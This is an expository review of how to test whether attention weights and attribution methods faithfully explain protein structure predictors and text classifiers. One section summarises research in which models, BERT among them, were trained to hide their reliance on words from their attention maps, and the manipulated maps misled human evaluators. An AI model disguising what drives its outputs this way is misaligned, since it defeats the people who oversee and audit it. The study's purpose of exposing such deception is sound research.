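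None of these tests can reliably detect an effect smaller than the random variation between runs. McBride and colleagues reduced the strain between repeats from 0.005 to 0.001 by averaging local neighbourhoods over several predictions. Using the same random seed for the original and altered sequences makes a pair of runs easier to compare, but doesn't show how much the result would vary with another seed. Both runs should also use the same number of recycles, because an early difference can grow or disappear from one pass to the next.

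### Scoring a ranking

Once researchers have chosen which output to measure and how to alter residues, they can test an attribution by hiding or restoring residues in the order it ranks them. A deletion curve plots the output as they hide residues one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They usually mask the residues rather than remove them from the sequence. If the ranking is faithful, the curve falls early. An insertion curve starts with every residue hidden and restores them in the same order, so it rises early if the ranking is faithful.

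Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure one point on each curve. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked residues, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them and $x_R$ the input with nothing else, then

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

The output $f$ could be the TM-score of each prediction against the original prediction, so $f(x)=1$. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction gets worse without the chosen residues. For sufficiency, lower values are better, and a value near zero means that the chosen residues are enough by themselves.

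Both numbers need to be compared with results for random sets of residues of the same size. Hiding any third of a protein might lower the TM-score by 0.2, in which case only a larger drop would be evidence that the attribution had identified the residues the predictor relies on.

### When one residue can stand in for another

Suppose a model's output is 1 if its input includes residue A or residue B, and 0 if it includes neither. When both are present, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is still there. A scan that hides one residue at a time therefore gives both a reliance of 0, even though hiding both together drops the output to 0.

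The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which the residues could appear. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. Each residue therefore gets 0.5. For $n$ residues the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\big]$$

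where $N$ is the full set of residues and $f(T)$ is the output when only the residues in $T$ are visible. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input.

Shapley values lose information too. If the model needed both residues and gave 0 whenever either was missing, each would again get 0.5, although hiding either one would now cost 1. The interaction between the two residues tells the cases apart:

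$$f(\{A,B\})-f(\{A\})-f(\{B\})+f(\varnothing)$$

This value is −1 when either residue alone is enough and +1 when the model needs both. A contact that the model infers from two positions varying together would score closer to +1.

Redundancy also complicates the curves. In a slightly larger example, either A or B is enough to contribute 0.7 to the output, and a third residue, C, contributes 0.3 on its own. Hiding one residue at a time gives C a score of 0.3 and the others 0, so the scan ranks C first. The Shapley values are 0.35 each for A and B and 0.3 for C, which puts C last.

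| Step | Scan ranking (C, A, B) | Shapley ranking (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output after hiding one residue | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Output after hiding two | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output with only one residue visible | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Output with only two visible | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The scan's ranking does better when one residue is hidden, but the Shapley ranking does better when two are. The insertion test gives the opposite result at each size. A comprehensiveness score for a single set size can therefore favour either method, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of scores against set size.

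Proteins probably contain a lot of redundancy. An incomplete list of contacts can be enough to determine a fold, so losing a few may not matter, and an alignment repeats much of the same evidence in hundreds of related sequences. Exact Shapley values can't be computed for a protein of 191 residues, because it has about 3 × 10⁵⁷ subsets of residues and each would need its own prediction. Practical methods sample subsets or exploit the structure of the model. Tsui et al. (2025), in *SHAP Zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-Zero Marginal Cost*, use one round of queries to build a sketch of the model, after which Shapley values and interactions for further sequences take almost no extra computation. They applied the method to models of guide-RNA efficacy, DNA repair and protein fitness, whose outputs are much simpler than a structure.

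### Mutating AlphaFold 3

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested the extent of this redundancy by measuring how much of a protein's sequence they could mutate before AlphaFold 3 predicted a different fold. They used 200 proteins that entered the Protein Data Bank after September 2021, the cutoff for AlphaFold 3's training data. Half were single chains and half were complexes of several chains. Within each half, 50 proteins had a relative in the pre-cutoff data with at least 30% sequence similarity, and 50 had no such relative.

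The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of the residues, keeping the earlier mutations at each level. They chose replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large polar residue in place of a small hydrophobic one. They also favoured positions near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core. Targeting buried residues directly gave almost the same results. They ran AlphaFold 3 with ten recycles, five samples, the same seed at every level and no templates.

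When 40% of their residues were replaced, single chains still kept their original fold on average, judged by a TM-score threshold of 0.5. More than 40% of the complexes also kept theirs. The folds collapsed only when 70% of residues were replaced. One protein, 7OCN, had a TM-score of 0.57 to its original prediction at 40% replacement and 0.27 at 70%. Having a relative in the pre-cutoff data made no discernible difference.

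Feldman and colleagues also deleted 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the residues. The large majority of single chains kept their fold even at 10%, or 19 residues in a protein of 191. Interfaces between chains were more fragile, and about half no longer matched the original prediction when 20% of the residues were replaced. With the same mutations, the predictor's measured reliance on a residue would therefore be low for the fold and higher for the interface.

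AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly, from an average ranking score of 0.73 at 5% substitution to 0.62 at 20%. Both scores are above 0.6, the usual threshold for a high-confidence prediction.

Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 fold-switching proteins, which take two different folds in experiments. All 15 are small single chains, which AlphaFold should predict best. The researchers mutated the residues or regions known to cause the switch, but the predictions stayed close to the original fold, with an average TM-score of 0.63 until the 40% level. A biologist who mutated residues and looked for changes in AlphaFold 3's predictions would have missed most of the residues that cause the switch.

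ESMFold was more sensitive to substitutions than AlphaFold 3. On the 100 single chains, its predictions diverged sharply from the original fold between 20% and 40% substitution, while AlphaFold 3's diverged gradually. For the protein 8RQT at 40% substitution, the TM-score between each model's new and original predictions was 0.29 for ESMFold and 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. ESMFold's predictions for the fold-switching proteins also diverged once more than 10% of the residues had changed. Feldman and colleagues don't claim that ESMFold's new structures were correct, and they had no experimental structures of the mutants to compare with.

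### Memorisation or the alignment?

The conference version of the study, *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, concludes that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorised templates, while the journal version says only that it may. The softer wording fits the evidence better. For single chains, AlphaFold 3's confidence had a correlation of 0.39 with how closely the protein resembled its best structural match from before the training cutoff, and almost none with how similar the two sequences were. This suggests that resemblance to earlier structures raises the model's confidence, but it doesn't show that memorisation kept the predicted folds in place after mutation.

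Feldman and colleagues offer several other explanations but don't choose between them. The training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so the model has had little chance to learn what a severely damaging mutation does. The model may also respond only when the damage is large enough to push it out of the original solution. Another possibility is that the alignment compensates for the damage to the sequence.

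The alignment explanation seems especially strong for the substitution experiments. Feldman and colleagues changed only the input sequence, so even a protein with 70% of its residues replaced came with an alignment of the original protein's relatives. (For deletions they also removed the matching alignment columns, because AlphaFold 3 requires all sequences to have the same length.) As a control, they built new alignments from the mutated sequences. The results hardly changed, and if anything the predictions became slightly more stable. But this control doesn't rule out the alignment explanation, since a database search with a heavily mutated sequence can still find the original family.

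The problem is worse for a single mutation. If a protein differs from its natural form at one of 191 positions, a sequence search will normally return the natural form among the closest matches. AlphaFold2's outer product mean averages over all sequences in the alignment, so in an alignment of 512, the mutated sequence has a direct weight of 1/512. The mutation also reaches the network through the protein's own row and the initial pair representation, but there is still more evidence for the original residue.

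Mutating the protein's sequence while leaving the alignment unchanged measures how much the predictor relies on that protein's own amino acid at a position. To measure reliance on the position itself, researchers would have to hide the whole alignment column, including the residues from related proteins. If hiding the column changes the predicted structure and mutating the residue doesn't, the model is using the position but getting its information from the related proteins. A high attention weight on that residue could then correctly indicate reliance on the position, even though no single mutation there changes the prediction.

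Tests such as those with CAAT mutate the residues that AlphaFold's attention marks. If single substitutions barely change the fold wherever they are made, every residue's reliance measured by TM-score is near zero, and random variation between runs determines the ranking. An attribution method can then match the ranking only by luck. Measuring strain or individual contacts, or mutating many residues at once, gives the method a fairer test.

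### Searching for the residues that matter

*ExplainableFold* (Tan and Zhang, 2023) searches for sets of residues that decide AlphaFold2's prediction, instead of scoring residues one by one. It hides residues by replacing them with the input symbol for an unknown amino acid. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of residues that brings the TM-score to 0.5 or below when hidden. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set that keeps the score above 0.5 when all other residues are hidden. With the interchangeable residues A and B, the necessary set has to contain both and the sufficient set only one, so comparing the two sets would reveal the redundancy.

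Trying every set is impossible, so Tan and Zhang give each residue a mask value between 0 (visible) and 1 (hidden) and adjust all the values by gradient descent. For the necessary set they minimise

$$\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathrm{TM}(S,S^*)-0.5+\alpha\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $S$ and $S^*$ are the original and the new structure and $m_i$ is the mask value of residue $i$. The first term pushes the TM-score below 0.5 by a margin $\alpha$. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones to a tenth, so there is little reward for going further. The second term charges for every hidden residue. At the end, residues with a mask value above 0.5 count as hidden.

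They ran this in OpenFold with AlphaFold2's weights, on proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind structure-prediction contest. Each protein took about five hours. For comparison, they also chose residues at random and by evolutionary conservation, taking those in the alignment columns that vary least.

| How the residues were chosen | Fold changed after hiding about a third | Fold kept with only about half visible |
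| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 7% of proteins | 36% |
| Most conserved | 16% | 42% |
| Search by Tan and Zhang | 40% | 76% |

The random row is consistent with Feldman and colleagues' later finding that hiding a third of the residues rarely changed the fold AlphaFold 3 predicted. Conservation did only a little better than random, although biologists often take conserved residues to be important. An attribution that highlights conserved residues would therefore look plausible but miss most of what the prediction depends on.

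The search did clearly better than both, but it had an advantage because it optimised the same TM-score limit that the test used. It still failed to change the fold in 60% of the proteins. Even when it succeeds, another run could find different residues that work equally well, so a mismatch between an attention map and a single set may reflect redundancy rather than an error in the map.

Which residues count as necessary also depends on the alignment. Rebuilding it at every step would have taken too much computation, so Tan and Zhang kept it fixed for 100 steps at a time, then searched the databases again with the partly hidden sequence. The TM-score jumped at each new search. For one protein, the residues that had kept the fold with the old alignment were not enough with the new one, and Tan and Zhang's method had to restore more. Some residues may therefore count as necessary because the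 database search needs them to find related sequences, even if the network makes little direct use of them.

A variant of the method looks for harmless and harmful substitutions. The harmless ones it found had a correlation of 0.80 with an older chemical measure that compares amino acids by volume and polarity. This correlation makes the results plausible, but only the hiding experiments test their faithfulness.

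### Attribution from gradients

Gradients take much less computation, since one backward pass through the network shows how the output would respond to a tiny change at each residue. But a plain gradient misses redundancy, just as a one-by-one scan does. The example in which either A or B is enough can be written as a smooth function, $F(a,b)=a+b-ab$, where 0 means hidden and 1 means visible. With both residues visible, the gradient for A is $1-b=0$.

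Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from an empty baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for A is $1-t$, which integrates to 0.5. B also gets 0.5, so the scores equal the Shapley values in this example. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Explaining Protein Folding Networks Using Integrated Gradients and Attention Mechanisms* (Myana and Jha, 2025) proposes applying the method to AlphaFold and ColabFold, a popular, faster way to run AlphaFold.

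DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values directly. It compares each layer's activity with its activity on reference inputs and passes the differences back to the input. Sibli, Panagiotou and Makris (2025) applied it to AlphaFold2 in *Enhancing protein structure predictions*. Hayes and Krishnan describe their work as a framework for studying how much each amino acid contributes to the final structure. DeepSHAP saves time by handling layers one at a time with simple rules, which work best where a layer is nearly linear. AlphaFold2 multiplies computed quantities in its attention layers, outer product mean and triangle multiplication, so its DeepSHAP scores may differ noticeably from the true Shapley values. A deletion curve would show whether the scores still rank residues usefully.

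Feldman and colleagues argue that when a predicted structure doesn't respond to mutations, the gradients carry no meaningful information about how sequence relates to structure. Their concern is protein design programs such as BindCraft, which use these gradients to improve sequences, but the argument would apply to all gradient methods. The claim seems too strong in general, since Tan and Zhang's search used gradients through AlphaFold2 and found far more influential residues than chance did. A ranking based on weak gradients may still be informative, so it is worth testing.

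### Inputs unlike the training data

Every test that hides or scrambles residues gives the model an input that differs from natural proteins. If the output changes, the model may have lost information it needs, or its output may be erratic because the input is unlike any it trained on. Integrated Gradients has this problem all along the path from the blank input to the real sequence, because an input halfway between a blank and a lysine doesn't correspond to any sequence.

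How serious this is depends on the model and on how much of the protein is altered. Protein language models are trained on sequences with a few masks, but hiding 40% of a protein at once departs much further from that training. Structure predictors are not trained on damaged proteins, which may explain AlphaFold 3's stability but also makes its response hard to interpret. The model always returns coordinates, even if the real chain would not fold. As McBride and colleagues point out, AlphaFold2 learned to predict the structures of stable proteins, and a predicted structure is no evidence that the protein folds. The correlations they found with fluorescence and enzyme activity were high only within about eight mutations of the natural protein.

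Hiding a random set of residues of the same size is a useful control, because it also gives the model unusual input. If hiding the top-ranked 20% damages the prediction much more than hiding a random 20%, the unusual input alone probably doesn't explain the damage. But top-ranked residues often cluster, and one long gap may be more unusual than many short ones. Hiding random stretches with the same pattern of gaps would be a fairer control.

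Researchers could also fill the hidden positions with amino acids that occur there in related proteins, so that the sequence looks natural. But at a conserved position, the replacement would usually be the original amino acid or a similar one, so this would remove little information where the predictor may rely heavily on the residue.

### Important to the model, but not to the immune system

A study of allergens shows how these tests can distinguish a faithful attribution from one that is only plausible. *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers that predict whether a protein causes allergies. Developers of such classifiers often show heat-maps whose highlighted residues seem to match the allergen's epitopes, the stretches that the immune system recognises. Yao and colleagues checked this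 on 61 allergens with epitopes known from experiments.

The three classifiers were accurate. One of them, a small version of ESM-2 with a trained classification layer, scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But none of their attributions matched the epitopes better than random scores did, and several did significantly worse. The attributions tested included Integrated Gradients, masking one residue at a time, and the attention weights the classifier uses to pool its residue vectors.

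A mismatch like this could mean that the attributions were noise. To test this, Yao and colleagues took 46 proteins that the ESM-2 classifier confidently called allergens and masked the 40% of residues that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The predicted allergenicity fell significantly more than when they masked a random 40%. Integrated Gradients had therefore found residues that the classifier relied on, even though they weren't the epitopes. Judging the method by whether its heat map matched the epitopes would have made it look worthless, although it was reasonably faithful to the classifier.

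The test masked many residues at once and compared the methods at only one set size, so it provides little evidence about whether the first five or ten residues in the ranking were the right ones. The epitope labels are also incomplete. They come from a database of published experiments, which cover some proteins and regions much better than others, and some unlabelled residues may belong to epitopes that nobody has tested.

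Yao and colleagues replaced every residue with each of the 19 alternatives to see what the classifier did respond to. Replacing glycines, lysines and cysteines lowered the predicted allergenicity most, while replacing methionines or arginines tended to raise it. Changes of electric charge had larger effects than swaps between similar amino acids. Across all 61 proteins, mutations outside the epitopes had larger effects than mutations inside them. The researchers infer that the classifier probably relies on the protein's overall composition and chemistry. They also trained a version of the model to predict epitopes alongside allergenicity, but this improved neither the classification nor the match between the model's attributions and the epitopes.

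If someone designing a less allergenic food protein mutated the highlighted residues, the classifier's score would fall because the classifier relies on them. But the epitopes could remain intact, and the new protein could be as allergenic as the old one.

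## Tests of attention weights as explanations in language models

From 2019 on, researchers who study language models put attention weights through tests of this kind. Most of the early tests used a classifier far simpler than AlphaFold, which reads a text such as a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. An encoder turns each word into a hidden vector $h_t$, a single attention head gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier computes

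$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. There is only one row of weights, and the weighted sum goes straight to the output, so attention has a better chance of being faithful here than deep inside a structure predictor. The difficulty is the encoder. It was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction and carries information from word to word. When the head gives a weight to word 12, the hidden vector there already contains traces of the whole review.

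### Comparing weights with gradients and erasure

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

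Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. With a recurrent encoder (a BiLSTM), the average τ across datasets of reviews, news, medical notes and questions ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The low values therefore seem to come mostly from the encoder mixing information between words.

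Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters, and Jain and Wallace concede that this noise may lower the scores. But the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and leaving words out, and on nearly all datasets those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because both measures miss redundancy and so could agree while being wrong about redundant words.

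### Swapping the weights

Jain and Wallace also changed only the attention weights of trained models. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. A very different set of weights, which emphasized "was", also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights 100 times changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

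To find such alternatives systematically, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap at all. For many texts, the search found weights with nearly the maximum divergence. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words carried nearly all the evidence.

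Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these swaps prove little. The attention module learned its weights together with the rest of the network, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. The search could also choose new weights for each text separately. An average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, and the classifier's output is a single number. Keeping that number and the sum of the weights fixed puts two conditions on 179 weights, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them, so it is not surprising that the search succeeded.

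For a stricter test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary. The first term measures the distance between their outputs, the second the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The adversary has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts.

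On IMDb, one such adversary had weights with an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's and an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. In general, though, changing the weights altered the outputs more than in Jain and Wallace's search, and on most datasets the outputs drifted apart as the weights did. This result partly supports both sides, because attention weights are less arbitrary than the swaps suggested, but a model can still make nearly the same predictions with a very different heat-map.

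Two models with different attention maps may rely on different words. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", one model could use "waste" and the other "boring", and both maps would be faithful. A different map from a different model is therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it looks.

### Is the attention layer needed at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models whose attention weights were fixed at the same value for every word. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets from the later experiments because a layer that the task doesn't need is a poor source of explanations. They then trained eight copies of the ordinary model from different random starting points. On the Stanford set of short film reviews, the copies had similar attention weights. On the diabetes notes, the weights for patients without diabetes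 varied a lot between copies, so a large difference between the original and adversarial weights means less there.

In their last experiment, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, this network should perform better with them than with uniform weights. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
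| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Stanford reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped on all four datasets, while the adversary's weights did harm on two. Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on words that predict the answer, but this does not show that the LSTM itself relies on those words. The adversary classified IMDb reviews about as well as the original although its weights were a poor guide to the predictive words, presumably because the hidden vectors it favoured had picked up the evidence from elsewhere in the review. The same limitation applies to reading contacts from attention maps with a second model.

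### Removing items until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden vectors by importance, a less demanding standard that ignores how the encoder produced those vectors from the words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels.

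Tests that removed a single item mildly supported attention weights as explanations. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But the changes were often tiny. Some of the models had one attention layer over words and a second over whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. In tests on the second layer, neither removal changed the label in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases. Serrano and Smith suspect that the sentences are often redundant, since several sentences of a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

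In one test, researchers removed items in order of attention weight until the label changed, then repeated this with other rankings. Ranking by attention changed the label with fewer removals than a random order did, but it often needed more than ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Many labels didn't change until a large share of the items was gone, even in texts of hundreds of words where only a few items had high attention weights. A heat map of those few items would have missed much of what kept the label from changing.

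The number of removals needed to flip a label also depended on the encoder. It was lower when the encoder could see only the neighbouring words, and lowest without an encoder. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden vectors, so no small set of vectors is decisive.

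### What "not explanation" means

The title of Jain and Wallace's paper claims more than their conclusion does. They conclude that one heat-map can't establish that the model made its prediction because of the highlighted words, since other heat-maps give the same prediction. They don't claim that attention layers are useless, and uniform weights lowered the F1 score on the diabetes notes by 0.07. The experiments also don't show that weights are unrelated to importance, since the item with the highest weight usually mattered more than a random one.

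The two sides also want different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that there may be several plausible explanations and that attention can offer one of them. They grant that someone who wants a faithful account of how a model connects input and output has reason to worry if very different weights give the same result. That worry applies to a biologist who chooses mutations from an attention map.

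### Models trained to hide what they use

Neither side had yet shown a model that relied on particular words while its own attention weights pointed elsewhere. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built such models on purpose. They chose tasks in which certain words are indispensable and added a penalty to the training loss for attention to those words:

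$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of penalised words. The penalty is zero if these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches one.

The clearest result concerns BERT, a transformer that, like ESM-2, learned by filling in hidden parts of its input. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to judge whether film reviews were positive, with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence added to each review. Only the review was useful for the task, and BERT was right 50.4% of the time without it. They blocked attention between the two texts so that the Wikipedia sentence couldn't absorb information from the review. Only the marker whose vector feeds the classifier could attend to both. After ordinary training, the attention head that attended most to the review put 96.2% of the marker's attention on it. When training penalized this attention, the figure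 fell below 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%.

In smaller models they traced how the information reached the output. A BiLSTM trained to tell whether a biography was about a man or a woman was still right more than 99% of the time after they set the attention on the pronouns to zero, because its recurrent encoder had copied the information into neighbouring words. A model without an encoder could not copy information this way. During training it had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights, as with the glycine in the earlier toy example. Its accuracy dropped to about 50% when they set those weights to zero.

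Attention maps can also mislead a reader by highlighting a position near the correct one. In a sequence-reversal task, some of the penalised models produced almost perfect output even though their attention maps were off by one or two positions. In a protein, a similar map might highlight residue 41 when the information came from residue 40.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the manipulated attention maps could fool people. Three graduate students looked at biographies that a model had classified as a physician's or a surgeon's, relying partly on gender. The students said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention highlighted, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. Their trust rating for the highlighted words fell only slightly, from 3.00 to 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Only three people took part, but the drop from 66% to none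 is very large.

These experiments show that a low attention weight doesn't prove a network ignores a position, since the network's accuracy can still depend on it. They don't show that AlphaFold's attention maps are misleading, because its developers had no reason to add such a penalty.

### Many weight tables, one output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that more than one set of attention weights could often have produced a head's output for a given input. They call the weights identifiable if only one set could have produced it.

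For a protein of 300 residues and a head whose value vectors have 32 entries, the argument runs as follows. The head's output at residue $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, a weighted sum of 300 vectors. Adding a change $\delta_j$ to each weight leaves the output as it was if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{300}\delta_j v_j=0$$

This is one equation for each entry of the value vectors, or 32 equations. The new weights must also add up to one, so the changes have to add up to zero:

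$$\sum_{j=1}^{300}\delta_j=0$$

That makes 33 linear equations for 300 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 300 − 33 = 267 dimensions. The dimension is higher if some of the equations follow from the others, as they would if the value vectors spanned fewer than 32 dimensions.

The weights must also stay positive. Softmax never gives an exact zero, so a small enough step along any of the 267 directions yields valid weights. The weights can change only slightly if nearly all the attention is on one residue. Each row of the map can change independently, so the full map, with its 90,000 cells, has at least 80,100 free directions. For the 191-residue chain 6KWC, the same calculation gives at least 158 free directions per row. A chain of 33 residues or fewer may have none.

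With three residues and value vectors of just one entry, there is a single free direction. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2. Raising the weights of the outer residues by the same amount and lowering the middle one by twice that amount leaves the output unchanged:

| Head | Weights | Output | Output if the middle value changes from 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
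| B | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Heads A and B have the same output, but their attention maps highlight different residues, which is the point of Brunner and colleagues' argument. The last column shows that the two sets of weights are interchangeable only for the original input. If a mutation changes the middle residue's value and the weights stay the same, head A's output nearly triples while head B's hardly changes. Which set the head uses therefore matters a great deal for determining which residues it relies on. The same applies to the weights that Jain and Wallace swapped in, since they preserved the prediction for the original text.

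### Can the head produce the other tables?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found that the proof leaves out how a head computes its weights and covers only how it uses them. The raw scores are dot products of queries and keys. If these vectors have $d_k$ entries, the table of scores has a rank of at most $d_k$, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most $d_k$ basic rows. The logarithm of an alternative attention map gives the scores that the head would need to produce it, up to a constant for each row. If the table of these scores has too high a rank, no queries and keys of that length can produce the map.

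Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a transformer trained to classify film reviews, with 64 entries in each key. They took reviews of 66 to 128 words or word pieces and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. Every map required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. But they built the maps at random, and a deliberate search for low-rank alternatives might succeed. They conclude only that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, but can still fail to be unique.

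They also suggest shortening the keys, which restricts the possible maps further. On the film reviews, a model with single-entry keys reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for one with 64-entry keys. The tasks were simple, though, and structure prediction may need longer keys.

AlphaFold2's row attention may not be subject to the rank limit, because its scores also include the pair bias. Each pair of residues has its own bias, so the table of biases can have any rank and could in principle supply the scores for any alternative map. However, all sequences in the alignment share the same table. A new table that preserved the head's output for the protein's own sequence would usually change its output for the related sequences, which have different value vectors. It is not known how many alternative maps a trained AlphaFold2 could produce.

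### Removing the free part of the weights

If part of an attention row has no effect on the output, one could subtract it and display the rest, which Brunner and colleagues call effective attention. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens (64 is the length of the value vectors) and became less similar as inputs got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on separator tokens but effective attention did not, so that peak had no effect on the heads' output.

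Effective attention can be negative and needn't add up to one, which makes it hard to read as shares of attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a variant called efficient attention. It removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the result still adds up to one. However, it can be negative, contrary to the paper's claimed proof, so it isn't always a proper set of attention weights. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The proof extends a result for two positions to longer sequences, and this example shows that the extension already fails at three.

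Naim and Asher tested their method on the LSTM-type models and text datasets from the earlier dispute, although they argue that the mathematics also covers transformers. As expected, the efficient weights gave almost the same predictions as the originals, because the method removes only what doesn't affect the output. Replacing them with very different efficient weights changed the predictions. This answers the objection that several explanations fit one output, because all equivalent weights reduce to the same efficient weights.

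However, this uniqueness makes the weights less useful for judging reliance. In the table above, heads A and B have the same efficient weights, one third for each residue, and the same effective attention scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Neither method can show that a change in the middle residue would affect head A far more than head B. Both methods describe the output for one input, and in doing so they discard the information that would help predict the effect of a mutation.

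### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The numbers from Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter come mostly from models with recurrent encoders and concern only the last attention layer, just before the output. None of them is an estimate for AlphaFold or ESMFold. Pruthi and colleagues included a transformer among their models, and Brunner and colleagues' algebra applies to any head that computes a weighted sum.

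One cause of the poor results in recurrent models may be weaker in transformers. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that a recurrent classifier has no incentive to keep a word's identity in its hidden vector, so the weight on that vector is weak evidence of the word's importance. They report that attention becomes a more credible explanation with remedies such as a residual connection from the word to its hidden vector and additional training on filling in masked words. ESM-2 has both features by design. However, Tutek and Šnajder's definition of a faithful explanation depends on which words a human reader would find relevant. This weakens their result, because by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they tested plausibility rather than faithfulness.

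Brunner and colleagues could largely recover each input word from its vector in BERT, though less reliably in the later layers. The word itself usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector, but its share shrank with every layer as other words contributed more. In a protein language model, an attention weight in an early layer should therefore be easier to attribute to one residue than a weight in a late layer.

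In structure prediction, Hayes and Krishnan ran a test similar to the one with uniform weights when they bypassed row attention in OpenFold. Predictions for most proteins got only slightly worse, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, row attention maps would be a doubtful source of explanations for those predictions.

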